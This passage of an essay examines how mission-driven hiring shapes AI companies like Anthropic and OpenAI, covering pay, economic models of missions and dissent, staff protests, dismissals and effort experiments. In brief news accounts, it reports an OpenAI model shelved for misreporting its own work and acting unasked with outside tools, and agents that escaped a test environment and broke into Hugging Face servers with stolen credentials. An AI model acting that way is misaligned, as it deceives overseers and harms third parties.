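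Anthropic may have to pay extra for people who are both highly skilled and worried about AI, because it is choosing from a smaller pool. That extra could cancel what it saves when people accept lower pay for the mission. SpaceX is a possible counterexample, since it also looks for people who believe in its mission, and they seem to put up with harder conditions rather than demand higher pay. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the two effects cancelled exactly, but even partial cancellation could leave a difference too small to see in the patchy information that outsiders have about pay.

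Another reply is that motivated people are worth more to an employer, so companies bid up their pay. Sceptics answer that everyone at a leading AI laboratory is already driven, so a little more enthusiasm can't add much. This objection is plausible for work that managers can measure, but less so for the unmeasured safety work discussed earlier, which depends on conviction.

Pay is also an unreliable guide to what most of a company's staff think. A company that offers similar terms to everyone has to set them high enough for the least willing person it needs to hire. Suppose 80 of its 100 engineers would accept a 30% pay cut for the mission and the other 20 would accept none. If the company needs all 100 and can't tell them apart, it has to pay the full market rate, even though most of its engineers care a great deal about the mission.

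So similar pay is weak evidence about how much Anthropic's staff value safety. It is better evidence that pay isn't keeping out people who don't value it. The forecast of a revolt could still be right, but it would need evidence other than salaries.

### What Anthropic pays

Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Base salary is the smaller part of what people there earn. The company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter, an average of $106,920 each per month, according to a report on its amended prospectus (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That comes to almost $1.3 million a year.

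According to figures in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), about $1.1 billion of the quarter's bill was share-based pay. The remaining $0.6 billion or so, spread over 5,300 employees, is roughly $450,000 a year each for salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Even without the shares, the average employee costs Anthropic more than the top of that advertised salary range.

The shares that staff already hold or have been promised are worth far more. At the offering price of $83, employees' options and restricted stock had a gross value of $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Employees will receive less than this because option holders must pay to turn their options into shares. Holdings also vary widely. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*,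 put at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more.

These fortunes are weak evidence of why the early hires joined. Suppose an engineer in 2022 turned down a package worth $1 million a year for one at Anthropic that seemed to be worth $700,000, partly in shares. If the shares then rose fiftyfold, the engineer would now seem to have joined for the money. Another engineer with no interest in safety might have joined because they guessed that the shares would rise. Selection depends on what people expected when they signed, which can't be inferred from share prices in 2026.

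The uncertainty is smaller for recent recruits. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at least four fifths of its current staff joined in that period. By then, it was clear that Anthropic was valuable and that its shares might be worth a lot. Some recruits surely had even better offers elsewhere, but for most engineers, a job at Anthropic now pays more than the alternatives, so the wage discount can't screen them.

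Anthropic's leaders seem to know this. Amodei has reportedly worried that such large sums could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. The interview question about the stock falling to zero looks like an attempt to screen for commitment now that pay no longer does. One candidate admitted on the anonymous workplace site Blind to answering that they would not be happy. That reaction is probably common, though other candidates may hide it better.

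Anthropic has also tried to avoid matching rivals' pay. MokaHR's *Talent & Culture Strategy at Anthropic* (2026), a recruitment blog's account of remarks by Amodei, reports that when rivals offered some employees between $100 million and $500 million in 2025, the company told them "You're here for the mission". Amodei said that matching the offers would damage the company's culture. Anyone who stayed without a matching offer turned down at least $100 million, which is much stronger evidence of motivation than anything said at interview. It isn't conclusive, because they also kept Anthropic shares that they may have expected to rise in value.

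In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and argues that the density of talent matters more than the number of people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization". A company that recruited only for skill would have less reason to expect that concern among its staff.

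Hiring can also affect formal control of a company. Anthropic created a class of stock for non-founder employees that has no economic rights but carries votes on certain limited matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. If so, hiring different people could eventually change the outcome of such a vote.

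### A mission adopted because it pays

The organisations discussed so far have leaders who believe in the mission, which also happens to attract staff. *Workers’ Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors* (Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer, 2025) instead studies companies that care only about profit and adopt a mission because it attracts motivated workers.

One model has two firms that compete for both staff and customers. The main example is nursing homes. Each firm first decides whether to adopt a mission, such as admitting people however ill they are, and then sets its wages and prices. The mission costs the firm β per customer and benefits society, but the firm ignores that benefit and adopts the mission only if doing so helps it compete.

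Workers differ in their motivation, γ. A job at the ordinary firm is worth w_F + γ to them, which is the wage plus the satisfaction of caring for people. A job at the firm with a mission is worth w_M + (1 + δ)γ, where δ measures the extra satisfaction that the mission provides. A worker prefers the firm with the mission if:

γ > (w_F − w_M) / δ

Suppose the ordinary nursing home pays $38,000, the one with a mission pays $35,000, and δ is 0.5. The threshold is then $6,000, so the home with the mission attracts workers who value caring for people at more than $6,000 a year, and they accept $3,000 less in pay. Raising its wage would lower the threshold and attract less motivated workers. Because motivated staff provide better care, the home with the mission can also charge its customers more.

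If both firms adopt a mission, this advantage disappears. Competition passes the cost of the mission and the savings on wages through to customers, and each firm earns exactly what it would have earned if neither had a mission. Workers are better off, but the owners gain nothing. Whether a firm wants a mission therefore depends on its rival as well as on β and δ. There are four possibilities:

| When a mission is profitable | Best choice if the rival has a mission | Best choice if the rival has none |
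|---|---|---|
| Always | Have one | Have one |
| Only as a way to stand out | Have none | Have one |
| Only if the rival has one too | Have one | Have none |
| Never | Have none | Have none |

Firms in the model choose only once. If real companies can choose again when circumstances change, the table also gives the conditions under which a strategic mission would last. A company could drop its mission if the mission's cost rose or workers cared less. It could also do so because a rival changed, even if nothing had changed at the company itself.

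Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's responsible practices, but the effect of copying differs between the rows. If a mission is profitable only when the rival has one too, copying makes everyone's mission more secure, though one defection can undo it. Anthropic's argument for revising its scaling policy is similar, since it holds that a careful company can't usefully hold back alone. Successful copying removes the first company's commercial reason for having a mission if the mission is profitable only as a way to stand out. It is unclear which row best describes AI companies.

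Barigozzi and colleagues also assume that a firm which adopts a mission really pays for it. In practice, a company could keep advertising the mission to recruits while spending less on it, at least until they noticed. Todor Markov, one of the twelve former OpenAI employees, made a similar accusation in a declaration filed with the brief, calling the company's charter "a smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic people without restraining its growth. In response to the filing, OpenAI again said that its mission would remain the same.

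Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he wrote this, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His willingness to risk that money is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about what OpenAI's leaders intended.

Recruits face the same difficulty in judging any employer. Leaders who believe in a mission and leaders who merely find it useful will behave alike while the mission is profitable. They act differently only when it starts to hurt the business, and even then their decisions can be ambiguous. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology,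 and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal hurt Anthropic, but a public stand of that sort also appeals to the people it wants to hire, so a purely strategic company might have made the same choice.

The model fits nursing homes better than AI companies in one respect. Staff account for most of what a nursing home does, whereas Anthropic's staff costs were only 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If everyone there accepted a 10% pay cut for the mission, the company would save 1.5% of revenue, hardly enough to justify a costly mission. The commercial case has to rest on attracting a fairly small number of researchers who wouldn't join for money alone. A strategic mission would then last only as long as those researchers cared about it, and whether the other few thousand employees cared would matter much less.

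## How safety-motivated staff check their employer

The researchers an AI company most wants to attract are also well placed to slow it down. They can work more carefully than asked, object internally, refuse a task, speak out publicly or threaten to leave. These options depend on different things, so a change in the company's goals can take away some of them but not others.

### Careful work that nobody measures

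Once a model has passed the required tests, a tester can stop or spend another week investigating an odd-looking result. Doing the extra work doesn't require courage, and often doesn't require permission. It matters because leaders can act only on dangers they know about, and they learn about most of them from staff.

Careful safety work can't stop a release by itself, because leaders can read a worrying report and go ahead anyway. An organisation can also easily lose this careful work without anyone noticing, because a thin report can look thorough.

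OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026, seems at first to be a good example of careful work changing a company's plans. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). The company thereby gave up releasing a model that was better than its earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided.

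The episode shows that internal testing can stop a release, but not that the testers' motivation mattered. OpenAI cited poor results on alignment tests, and a competent team that cared only about its pay might have reported the same results. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had found the problem by investigating something nobody had asked them to, or had persuaded reluctant leaders not to launch, but there is no public sign of either.

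OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to be careful. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After that, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been a commercial risk as well as a safety one.

### Objecting and refusing

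Internal objections carry weight because the staff who raise them often know more about the danger than the people deciding. Their objections carry more weight when they can cite a rule that the leaders have publicly accepted.

Objections therefore become weaker when a formal change of goal removes the rule, even if the company punishes nobody for making them. Staff also can't object to dangers they haven't heard about.

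Objections can also become less welcome over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one account, from a man who left unhappy, but outsiders would find this sort of change hard to see.

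Refusing a task is more forceful, because the work doesn't get done until somebody else agrees to do it. In 2018 a group of Google engineers declined to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that Google postponed the feature. Google later sold cloud services with that kind of security, so the refusal only delayed the work.

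Refusing to do work is most effective when few people have the necessary skill and they refuse together. Managers can weaken a refusal by quickly reassigning the work, or by dividing it so finely beforehand that nobody sees what the pieces are for. AI systems that write most of a company's code make reassignment easier.

### Why a leader who needs willing staff may decide more carefully

An employee who thinks a project is a mistake can also accept it but put little effort into it. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) analysed what happens when leaders expect this. In their model, a decision maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out. Each has personal preferences between projects, and success depends on both the choice and the implementer's effort. Their 2005 working paper called the implementer's reluctance "passive resistance" and found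 that some of it can improve decisions.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. A leader must choose between releasing a model now and delaying it. A successful release is worth 1 to the leader and a successful delay 0.6, so the leader leans towards releasing. Let p be the chance that releasing is the right choice, and 1 − p the chance that delaying is.

The team can see the same evidence. Its effort equals the chance that the chosen project is right, multiplied by what success would be worth to the team. Call that value R for a release and D for a delay. The leader then expects p × pR from releasing and 0.6 × (1 − p) × (1 − p)D from delaying, and so releases when:

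p / (1 − p) > √(0.6D / R)

The table gives the result for four teams. The errors are shares of all decisions, assuming that every value of p is equally likely.

| Team | R | D | Leader releases if p is above | Wrong releases | Needless delays | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the leader's preference | 1.0 | 0.6 | 38% | 20% | 7% | 47% |
| Has no preference | 0.8 | 0.8 | 44% | 16% | 10% | 46% |
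| Prefers delay | 0.6 | 1.0 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 47% |
| Strongly prefers delay | 0.3 | 1.0 | 59% | 9% | 17% | 39% |

A leader who favours release and has a like-minded team will release a model even when that is probably the wrong choice. If the team prefers delay, the leader still favours release but behaves as if unbiased, because the team won't put much effort into a doubtful release, which makes it less attractive.

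The drawback of dissent is that a team that prefers delay does weaker work on releases that were right. In this example, the better choices almost make up for the weaker work, so the company succeeds about as often as before and makes fewer wrong releases. If the team is too reluctant, needless delays become more common and the company succeeds less often.

Landier and colleagues describe another benefit, which arises when the implementer can't see the evidence and has to judge from the order itself. An order to release is a weak sign that releasing is right if the leader is known to want a release and the team would go along with anything. It is a stronger sign if the leader had to overcome the team's reluctance. At the release thresholds in the table, the average chance that releasing is right, given an order to release, is 69% with a like-minded team and 75% with a team that prefers delay.

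Decisions improve in this way only if the leader needs the team's effort, foresees the staff's reluctance, and can't replace them with more willing people. Any of these conditions could fail at an AI company. For example, if AI systems will do the work equally well whatever the staff think, the staff's preferences no longer affect the decision, and the leader releases whenever p is above 38%.

A larger commercial reward also makes the leader more willing to release. Suppose new investors or a stock market listing make a successful release worth 3 to the leader instead of 1. Even with the team that prefers delay, the leader will now release whenever p is above 37%. The staff are just as reluctant, but the reward is large enough for the leader to accept half-hearted work.

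Besley and Ghatak's finding that employers do best with workers who share their mission seems to conflict with this, but the two results are compatible if the disagreement starts after hiring. When a company's leaders and staff all put safety first, there is little dissent and little need for it. If the leaders then become keener to release, the staff they hired earlier become the third team in the table without changing their own views. Mission-motivated hiring therefore leads to dissent only when the goals shift, much as it makes an organisation slower to change. The potential for dissent lasts as long as those staff stay and the leaders still need them.

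### When everyone shares an outlook

Employees object only if they think their leaders are wrong, and a company that recruits for one outlook may end up with staff who all make the same mistake.

*On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), by the economist Eric Van den Steen, gives two reasons why people in an organisation come to think alike. They prefer colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect such colleagues to decide as they would. Once they work together, they also learn from the same experiences. Neither process requires anyone to value conformity. An interviewer who is convinced that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons will naturally think that a candidate who agrees has good judgement.

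Adding reviewers doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. If ten reviewers each independently miss a given flaw one time in five, all ten will miss it only about once in ten million times. But if 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of them would think to look for, all ten will miss those flaws, and so would a hundred reviewers chosen in the same way.

At a safety-minded AI company, the most consequential belief staff share is probably that it is better for careful people to build AI than to leave it to others. Someone who rejects that belief is unlikely to apply. So mission-motivated hiring can bring in many people who will argue about how to release a model, but very few who will argue that the company shouldn't be building it. Anthropic used a version of that belief to justify dropping its promise to pause, and both its hiring and people's own decisions to apply had favoured those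 who would find the argument plausible.

Canice Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) argues that public bodies should often hire people with a bias, because bias gives them a reason to work when nobody can measure their results. A police force needs people who want to catch criminals more than the average citizen does, and a social service needs people who are more sympathetic to its clients. By this logic, an AI company should want testers who enjoy finding fault with models, even if they exaggerate some dangers.

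But Prendergast also found that self-selection can attract the wrong people as well as the right ones, because those who care most about an agency's decisions are keenest to join, whichever way they want the decisions to go. An AI company may similarly attract both the people most worried about AI and the people most excited by it. Having both factions might reduce the company's blind spots but would make it harder for leaders to know which kind of person they were promoting.

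Staff may also check their leaders less closely because those leaders profess the same mission. An engineer at an oil company probably assumes that managers will cut corners if nobody is watching, whereas one whose chief executive writes long essays about catastrophic risk may assume that somebody senior has already thought about the problem. That trust is reasonable while the leaders deserve it, but staff can go on trusting them after their priorities have changed.

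Trust of this kind appears to have limits. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed criticisms made by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over the company's safety practices. Some safety researchers also see a need for people who don't share their employer's outlook. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and researchers on OpenAI's own safety team later pressed the company to keep outside auditors involved.

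### Speaking in public

A public statement brings in people the leaders don't employ, including customers, journalists and legislators. People take it seriously because insiders know things that outsiders can't find out, and because employees usually stand to lose something by criticising their employer.

The cost can be high enough to silence people. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclosed risks after other channels had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also wanted an end to agreements under which departing workers could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Newsday reported that OpenAI had recently released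 its former employees from such agreements after an outcry on social media. Four of the signatories were OpenAI employees who did not give their names. (Legal protection for whistleblowers is covered later, with other safeguards.)

Two years later, far more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which was published on 28 July 2026 and asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building advanced AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They included Dario Amodei. A day later there were more than 1,200, several of them senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

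The letter is good evidence that concern about safety is widespread inside these companies, but weaker evidence that staff are restraining their employers, because the signatories were asking the government for help and many of their bosses agreed with them. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", which a company can say without delaying anything it has planned.

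The letter could still have an indirect effect. Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing alone is that its competitors would carry on. If governments had tools to slow every company at once, that reason would be much weaker, and staff at each company could more easily hold leaders to their stated willingness to slow down.

The letter's influence is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier. That accident had apparently persuaded Altman of much of what the signatories wanted. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the pace of AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt.

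Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees put more direct pressure on their companies. In a letter described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of their AI systems. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The employees were asking their own leaders to turn down business, so the leaders couldn't satisfy them just by agreeing in principle.

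### Threatening to leave

All these routes work better if the company's leaders fear losing the people who use them. Curi writes that elite AI researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers openly criticise company strategy on social media, and one OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep them. If leaders believe that, researchers can influence a decision without resigning.

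The best evidence of staff influence concerns OpenAI's politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

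OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions" is what it sees in its own technology and how quickly the capabilities are advancing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and would rather shape regulation than fight rules they now regard as inevitable.

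These explanations overlap. Researchers are the first to see how fast capabilities are advancing, so a leader who is responding to the technology is partly responding to what they report. The Brockman decision is the most specific evidence, because it concerned one donation that researchers had openly opposed, but even there he may have had other reasons. Researchers probably had some influence on OpenAI's policy, but the public record doesn't show how much. All these examples concern lobbying, and none shows staff changing a decision about whether to train or release a model.

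The threat to leave loses its force if the company can find replacements, if staff can't afford to give up shares they have yet to receive, or if leaders think the staff are bluffing. A more basic weakness is that staff can make the threat for any purpose. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used it against the board whose job was to protect the mission.

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and Lawfare wrote that the board's safety-focused members lost their positions instead. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he was already worried about OpenAI's culture and that the change of directors deepened his concern.

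OpenAI's staff could have signed out of concern for safety, although critics often take the signatures as proof that they cared more about money. They did have money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, was in danger. But the board had told them very little about its reasons, and an employee who cared deeply about safe AGI could reasonably have thought that destroying the company over an unexplained complaint would leave the field to less careful rivals. Others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had.

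Microsoft's offer also reduced what staff would lose by carrying out their threat to leave. Employees who quit normally give up their colleagues and their project, but these staff could move together and continue the same work under the same chief executive. Signing was therefore easy whatever a person's motives, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many staff were committed to the mission.

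The revolt does show that a mission-motivated workforce won't necessarily side with the people formally responsible for the mission. When the board and the chief executive disagreed, each claiming to serve the mission, almost all the staff backed the chief executive they knew. To win staff support in such a dispute, a board would at least have to tell them what the chief executive had done wrong.

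### The October 2026 dismissals

Employers can also threaten staff with dismissal. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

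OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it fired them for a breach of trust. It denies that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A research leader's internal memo praised the three researchers' contributions to safety. A spokesperson said there had been a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but OpenAI did not directly answer when the news site TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*).

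The three dispute this in a letter they sent to OpenAI's safety bodies and published on 8 October. They deny leaking to the press a concern that OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor, and they say that their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs. Each also gave a separate account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the account for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

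Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, no independent body is known to have reviewed the case, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Any company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and a commitment to safety doesn't entitle people to ignore them. A genuine misunderstanding could have arisen, because the researchers' letter describes internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time".

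In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. He says the company told him it would have warned him instead of dismissing him if he had not also written a memo about its poor security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

If the remaining staff knew exactly what the three dismissed employees had done, and it was clearly wrong, they could avoid doing the same and keep raising concerns. Without those details, a cautious employee will probably avoid anything similar, including frank conversations with outside evaluators that the rules allow. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for giving so little detail, but doing so makes staff more reluctant to speak up, even if the dismissals were justified.

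The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and OpenAI said in its internal memo that it wanted the same things. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors can see. Whether OpenAI does so will be better evidence of its intentions than either side's account of why it dismissed them.

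## Effort among staff who stay after a change of mission

An employee who dislikes a company's new direction can stay, say nothing and work less hard. The economic model described earlier predicts a drop in effort if the bonus stays the same. This is hard to test in real workplaces because people choose where they work. A charity's committed staff, for example, might have worked just as hard at a bank. Several economists have therefore run experiments in which they assign workers to missions.

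### Working for the other side

In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) wanted a mission that some workers would oppose. Hardly anyone opposes a cancer charity, so they used the 2012 US presidential election. They surveyed students at Middlebury College about their politics, and about two weeks later began bringing them into a laboratory to address and stuff campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. They randomly assigned each of the 207 students who took part to Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's.

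The students had 15 minutes and received $20. In some sessions they also earned 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter.

| Average letters finished | $20 only | $20 plus pay per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for their own candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Working for the opponent | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across all sessions, matched students finished 72% more letters than mismatched students. Paying per letter raised output by 13% among matched students and by 86% among mismatched students. The 86% increase made up for about two thirds of the output lost to the mismatch.

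The 72% gap includes both students who did no work and students who did less of it. About a third of the mismatched students finished no letters, compared with one of the 104 matched students. Those who finished none seem to have kept their $20, whereas most employers would dismiss someone who did nothing. This part of the gap is therefore better evidence about refusing work than about slacking.

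Among students who did some work, the matched ones finished 19% more letters than the mismatched ones. On flat pay, the difference was about five letters, with mismatched students averaging eleven. With pay per letter, it was less than one letter. The flat-pay result is more relevant to safety testing, because an employer can't measure how carefully someone looked for a flaw the way it can count letters.

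Most of the gap seems to come from mismatched students doing less rather than matched students doing more. In the earlier survey, students could offer part of a possible $100 prize to either campaign. Carpenter and Gong treated those who offered nothing as roughly indifferent. Compared with this group, matched students who cared finished 27% more letters and mismatched students who cared finished 43% fewer. This comparison is less secure than the main result because indifference wasn't assigned at random.

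Larger gifts didn't go with more work from matched students, but each extra $10 went with about half a letter less from mismatched ones. If employees behave similarly, a company that seeks out the most fervent believers gets little extra effort from their fervour while they agree with it, and loses the most when they stop agreeing. (Then again, 15 minutes of stuffing envelopes doesn't give a fervent believer much chance to stand out.)

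Effort also depended on the size of the disagreement. Students had placed themselves and both candidates on a seven-point political scale. Those one step away from the candidate they worked for did about as many letters as those with no gap, while those four steps away did about seven fewer. An employer whose mission changes slowly might therefore see no change in effort for some time. This is a guess, because the experiment compared different students and no candidate changed position during it.

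### When the alternative is another good cause

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Cassar (2018), in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, had some participants work for a charity they had picked, some for a charity another participant had picked, and some for no charity. For the first two groups, more effort meant a larger donation. People worked harder when they had a charity, and employers who didn't care about the cause took advantage of this by offering lower pay. But people worked no harder for a charity they had picked than for one someone else had picked. Cassar repeated the comparison with especially motivated people and still found no difference.

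The two experiments probably had different results because only one had mismatched participants work for a cause they opposed. In that experiment, a Democrat might stuff envelopes for Romney, while in the other, mismatched participants worked for a stranger's favourite charity, which they could still see as a good cause.

Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, found an intermediate effect among people who had chosen to work for a mission, 42 full-time employees of a humanitarian organisation in Germany. They chose an effort level from 1 to 15, and higher levels cost them more of their own earnings. Their effort produced a donation, either to an aid project of their choice or to a local theatre.

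At the lowest rate of pay, someone who cared only about money would have chosen an effort level of 1. The employees chose 6.64 on average for the aid project and 5.02 for the theatre, so they kept about 70% of their effort above the selfish level when the cause had nothing to do with their employer's. At the highest rate of pay, average effort was almost the same for the two causes, at 11.48 and 11.10. Students in a repeat of the experiment behaved similarly, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to charity workers.

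The published version, *The incentive effects of missions* (Gerhards, 2015), added a third experiment in which people played several rounds, and this time missions had no general effect on effort. Koppel and Regner suggest in *What drives motivated agents* that missions have less consistent effects in repeated games because workers may come to suspect over time that employers support a cause only to get more work out of them.

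Koppel and Regner ran an experiment to test whether workers care about the mission itself or about the employer sharing it. Participants acting as firms offered a wage and could give a tenth of their profit to charity. In some rounds the money went to the worker's favourite charity, and the worker didn't know which charity the firm preferred. In others it went to the firm's favourite, which could differ from the worker's.

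Workers made the most effort when they knew that the firm shared their preference for a charity. When the money went to their favourite charity but they didn't know what the firm thought of it, they worked no harder than they did for a charity they hadn't chosen. The effect was small, at most about 0.3 points when average effort was about 3 out of 10, and it had faded by the middle of the wage range. I wouldn't rely on this result alone, but it fits another. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2017) reports an experiment with an Italian firm in which charitable incentives backfired when the firm used them to get more effort, especially among workers who didn't care about the cause and took the incentive only as a sign of what their employer was like.

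If these results hold in ordinary jobs, a company can lose effort without cutting its safety work. Employees may start to do less if they notice that leaders no longer believe in the work but keep funding it because it pleases staff, even though the projects they joined for continue. Effort may also fall if employees discover that the mission was always a recruiting device, including among those who never believed in it.

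It isn't clear whether high pay protects a company from such losses. In experiments by Gerhards and by Koppel and Regner, a better match had less effect as pay rose. But *Efficiency Wages with Motivated Agents*, by Armouti-Hansen, Cassar and colleagues, found that having a mission raised effort by about the same amount whatever the wage.

Most of these experiments also leave out self-selection, which mission-motivated hiring relies on. In Fehrler and Kosfeld's experiments, supporting a cause they had picked did not make workers put in more effort when the experimenters decided which jobs came with a cause, but people who had chosen a job with a cause over one without did work harder. A company full of people who chose it for its mission may therefore have more effort to lose than experiments with random assignment suggest.

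None of these experiments included a mission shift either. Participants knew from the start of each task whom their work would benefit, and none had spent years working for an employer that then changed its goals.

### A change of president

The best evidence on a real change of mission comes from the US government, whose priorities can change suddenly when a new president takes office. Most civil servants keep their jobs, so the same people then work towards a mission they like less, or more, than the old one.

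In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records with voter registrations to identify civil servants' party affiliation. They measured the performance of more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose suppliers and supervise their contracts. The data covered about 1.1 million contracts for services and building works between 2004 and 2019, but none from the Department of Defense, which doesn't disclose its employees' names. The main measure was the cost overrun, or how much a contract's final cost exceeded its expected cost, as a percentage of the expected cost. The average overrun was 18.6%.

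Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with the same officer's contracts under other presidents. Simply comparing Democratic officers with Republican ones would be misleading, because the two groups may have different skills or handle different contracts.

Suppose that after a Democrat replaces a Republican as president, inflation adds one percentage point to every overrun. Suppose also that a Democratic officer's overruns stay at 18%, while a Republican officer's rise from 18% to 20%. Inflation affects both officers equally, so the two-point gap between them arises because the Democrat has gained a president they agree with and the Republican has lost one. Half of that gap, one point, is therefore the effect of working under a president the officer disagrees with.

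When a procurement officer was politically misaligned with the president, the cost overrun rose by about 1% of the contract's expected value, or 6% of the average overrun. On a contract worth $90,000, close to the average, that is roughly $1,000. The earlier working paper, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), reported an increase of 8% of the average overrun.

The effect was about the same when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush as when Donald Trump succeeded Obama, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one president or party.

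Being out of step also had a larger effect on contracts where the officer's judgement matters more. It added 1.8 percentage points to the overrun on contracts above $25,000, but only 0.4 on smaller ones, too little to distinguish from chance. It also lengthened delays by about 4% of the average on contracts expected to last 148 days or more, though it had no clear effect on delays overall.

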